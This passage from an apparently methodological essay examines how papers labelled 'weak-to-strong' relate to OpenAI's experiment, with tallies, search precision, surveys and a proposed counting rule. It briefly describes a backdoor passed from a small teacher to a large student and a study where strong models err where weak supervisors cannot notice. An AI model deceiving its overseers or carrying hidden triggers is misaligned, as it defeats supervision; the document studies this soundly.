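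- Training on the difference between two weak models (1): Zhu and colleagues, with WSPO.
- Guidance during decoding (2): Zhou and colleagues; Ding and colleagues.
- Correction (1): Ji and colleagues, with Aligner.
- Weights (1): *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the ExPO paper.
- Attacks and backdoors (3): Zhao and colleagues; *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024); *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024).
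- Data selection (1): Li and colleagues.
- Image generation (2): Bai and colleagues; *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026).
- Older uses (3): the papers on weak-to-strong consistency from 2022 and 2024.

Under a strict definition, a paper belongs if it is mainly about a strong model learning a task from a weak model's labels or answers. The 22 papers in the first two groups qualify. A broad definition also includes papers in which a weaker model helps train, correct or guide a stronger one towards behavior its developers want. This adds WSPO, Aligner, Superfiltering and the two guidance papers, for a total of 27.

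The precision of a title search depends on the definition and on the exact search:

| Titles counted | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 22 (61%) | 27 (75%) |
| The 34 that still have the phrase in their titles | 22 (65%) | 26 (76%) |
| The 36 plus 14 from the list by Yao and colleagues | 36 (72%) | 41 (82%) |
| The 19 with the full phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) |

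A quarter of the 36 titles don't meet even the broad definition. The third row shows how easily the choice of sources changes the result. All 14 extra papers are about training on weak labels, because Yao and colleagues were reviewing that subject. Adding them makes the use of "weak-to-strong" look more consistent than it is.

A simple improvement is to search titles for the full phrase "weak-to-strong generalization". As the last row shows, this removed every false inclusion and lost only three of the 22 strict cases, which have "reasoning", "trustworthiness" and "alignment" in place of "generalization". The search has to match the words as a phrase, since the title of the segmented guidance paper contains all of them separately. It also works only for titles, because abstracts can use the full phrase more loosely. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, use it in their abstract for a method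 that doesn't train the large model.

The papers on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off, are the hardest to classify. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, a small teacher model with a backdoor passes it on to a large student through training. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks*, a defense paper that was placed in the attack group, also has a weak teacher and a strong student. Mechanically, both are closer to OpenAI's design than weak-to-strong search is. Counting them would raise the strict precision to 67% and the broad precision to 81%. Leaving out *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which combines two weak models to produce its training data, would lower the strict precision to 58%.

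This is a convenience sample. Many of the search terms came from topics already known to use the label, so the size of each group partly reflects the choice of terms. The searches also missed Song and colleagues' paper on Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the pilot study on safety and legal reasoning, and the paper on test-time alignment of flow models, all of which have the phrase in their titles. They found only 12 of the 26 titles with the phrase on Yao and colleagues' list. The tally shows that a title search mixes different kinds of work, but not how many papers of each kind exist.

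### Differences among the papers that belong

Even the 22 strict cases use "strong" in different ways. In Oliveira and Paquette's study of simple two-layer networks, the stronger model is the wider one. In one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the teacher and the student can represent exactly the same functions, but the student can still do better because it is trained on too few of the teacher's answers to reproduce the teacher exactly. "Strong" here describes the student's performance after training, whereas Burns and colleagues used it for a model that was more capable from the start.

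A count also gives equal weight to papers that support the original finding and papers that limit it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that strong models that learned answers without step-by-step reasoning scored 13.6% on school mathematics, below their weak teacher's 14.6%. *Generalizing Trust* tested whether fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness improve from teacher to student. Fairness did not improve under ordinary training, and privacy did not improve even when both models were trained with an extra penalty meant to make them more trustworthy.

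Yang and colleagues looked for a more worrying failure, in which a strong model makes mistakes where its weak supervisor is least likely to notice them. They trained strong models to be harmless using a weak model's labels, while a second goal, such as helpfulness, conflicted with harmlessness. In almost all their experiments, the strong model made some mistakes on questions that it knew how to answer and the weak model didn't. The problem grew with the gap in ability between the models. Such papers are good evidence that the original weak-to-strong experiment started a line of research, but a large number of them wouldn't show that its result is reliable.

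### How surveys and reading lists sort the papers

Relying on surveys, which have already sorted the literature, does not reliably avoid the problem, because the result depends heavily on the survey's subject. Two surveys posted three days apart in December 2024 show this.

*The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) covers methods for aligning AI systems that surpass people. Its section on weak-to-strong generalization includes the 2023 experiment, the paper by Yang and colleagues on deception, two papers that use several supervisors, and applications to reasoning and vision. All six are about training on weak labels. The section doesn't include weak-to-strong search, which had been out for seven months. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), an overview from the same month, likewise defines weak-to-strong generalization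 as improving a stronger model with a weaker supervisor and traces it to OpenAI.

*A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) covers methods that improve a model's output without changing its weights. Under "Model-Aided Self-Improvement", it lists DExperts with methods that use experts and anti-experts, and contrastive decoding with methods that use small or amateur models. None of its category names contains "weak-to-strong". A reader who relied on these two surveys would see two separate subjects and have no reason to think they share a name.

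Less formal lists are broader. In early 2024, a team at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research program, compiled a reading list on weak-to-strong generalization. Its "Related Papers" include Superfiltering and Aligner, but also *Co-Supervised Learning*, which follows OpenAI's design closely. One of its three "Key Papers" is about training on easy examples and doesn't have the label in its title. The list was meant to help people learn about the topic and does that well, but its headings don't show which papers continue the experiment.

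The related-work section by Yang and colleagues falls between these approaches. It describes all the later papers it names as follow-up studies based on the experiment, but separately groups four that "apply the weak-to-strong idea to enhance the LLM performance". Anyone counting follow-up studies from this section would be using a broad definition without stating it.

### What a citation stands for

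Researchers who study citations have long known that many citations matter little to the papers that contain them. In 1975, Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan examined the references in 30 physics papers and judged about two-fifths of them perfunctory, meaning they mainly acknowledged other work in the area and weren't needed for the argument. The same distinction applies to machine learning papers today, though the proportion may be different.

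Superfiltering, by Li and colleagues, mentions OpenAI's experiment in one sentence, as work in "a similar spirit", and describes it as using a weaker ChatGPT to generate training data for GPT-4. ChatGPT wasn't one of the weak supervisors, but the mistake doesn't affect the paper because the method doesn't depend on the experiment. Li and colleagues credit their own question, whether a small model can select data for a larger one, to a 2020 study of small classification models.

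In 1978, the information scientist Henry Small gave a more generous account of brief citations, arguing that a frequently cited document becomes a "concept symbol", a standard way of referring to an idea. When he examined how chemists cited well-known papers, he found that they mostly agreed on what each paper stood for. Even a half-sentence citation of this kind is useful because it tells readers which idea the author means.

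OpenAI's paper has become a concept symbol for several ideas. Xu and colleagues cite it for a student that outperforms its teacher. Hu and colleagues cite it for a setting in which a small model guides a larger one, *Trust Your Guide* cites it on oversight, and Bai and colleagues cite it for a general idea that also covers boosting. A citation count combines these uses, so it measures how widely people know the paper but not how many of them continued its research.

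One remedy, suggested by Small's method, is to read the sentences that cite the paper and sort them by the idea they refer to. This takes only a few minutes per citing paper and would separate most of the cases above.

### A workable counting rule

A count of the research that followed the experiment could work like this:

1. Collect candidates in two ways, by searching titles and abstracts for "weak-to-strong" and its variants and by gathering citations of every version of OpenAI's paper. Using both catches papers like *Great Models Think Alike*.
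2. Identify each paper by its permanent number, not its title, and record the searches, the date and the titles as they stood that day.
3. Count a paper as a continuation if it cites the experiment for its question, design or result, and if it trains a strong model on a weak model's labels or answers or proves something about such training.
4. Count guidance, correction and other uses of a weak model separately, under their own names, and leave out papers that share only the words.
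5. List the borderline cases and give the total with and without them. If possible, have two people sort the papers independently and report how often they disagree.

Under this rule, Goel and colleagues' paper counts as a continuation, while ExPO and the jailbreaking paper don't. Weak-to-strong search goes under guidance, with a note that its appendix includes a training experiment. WSPO is borderline because its strong model doesn't learn from the weak models' answers. The first version of Aligner is also borderline because only one of its two uses involves training the large model.
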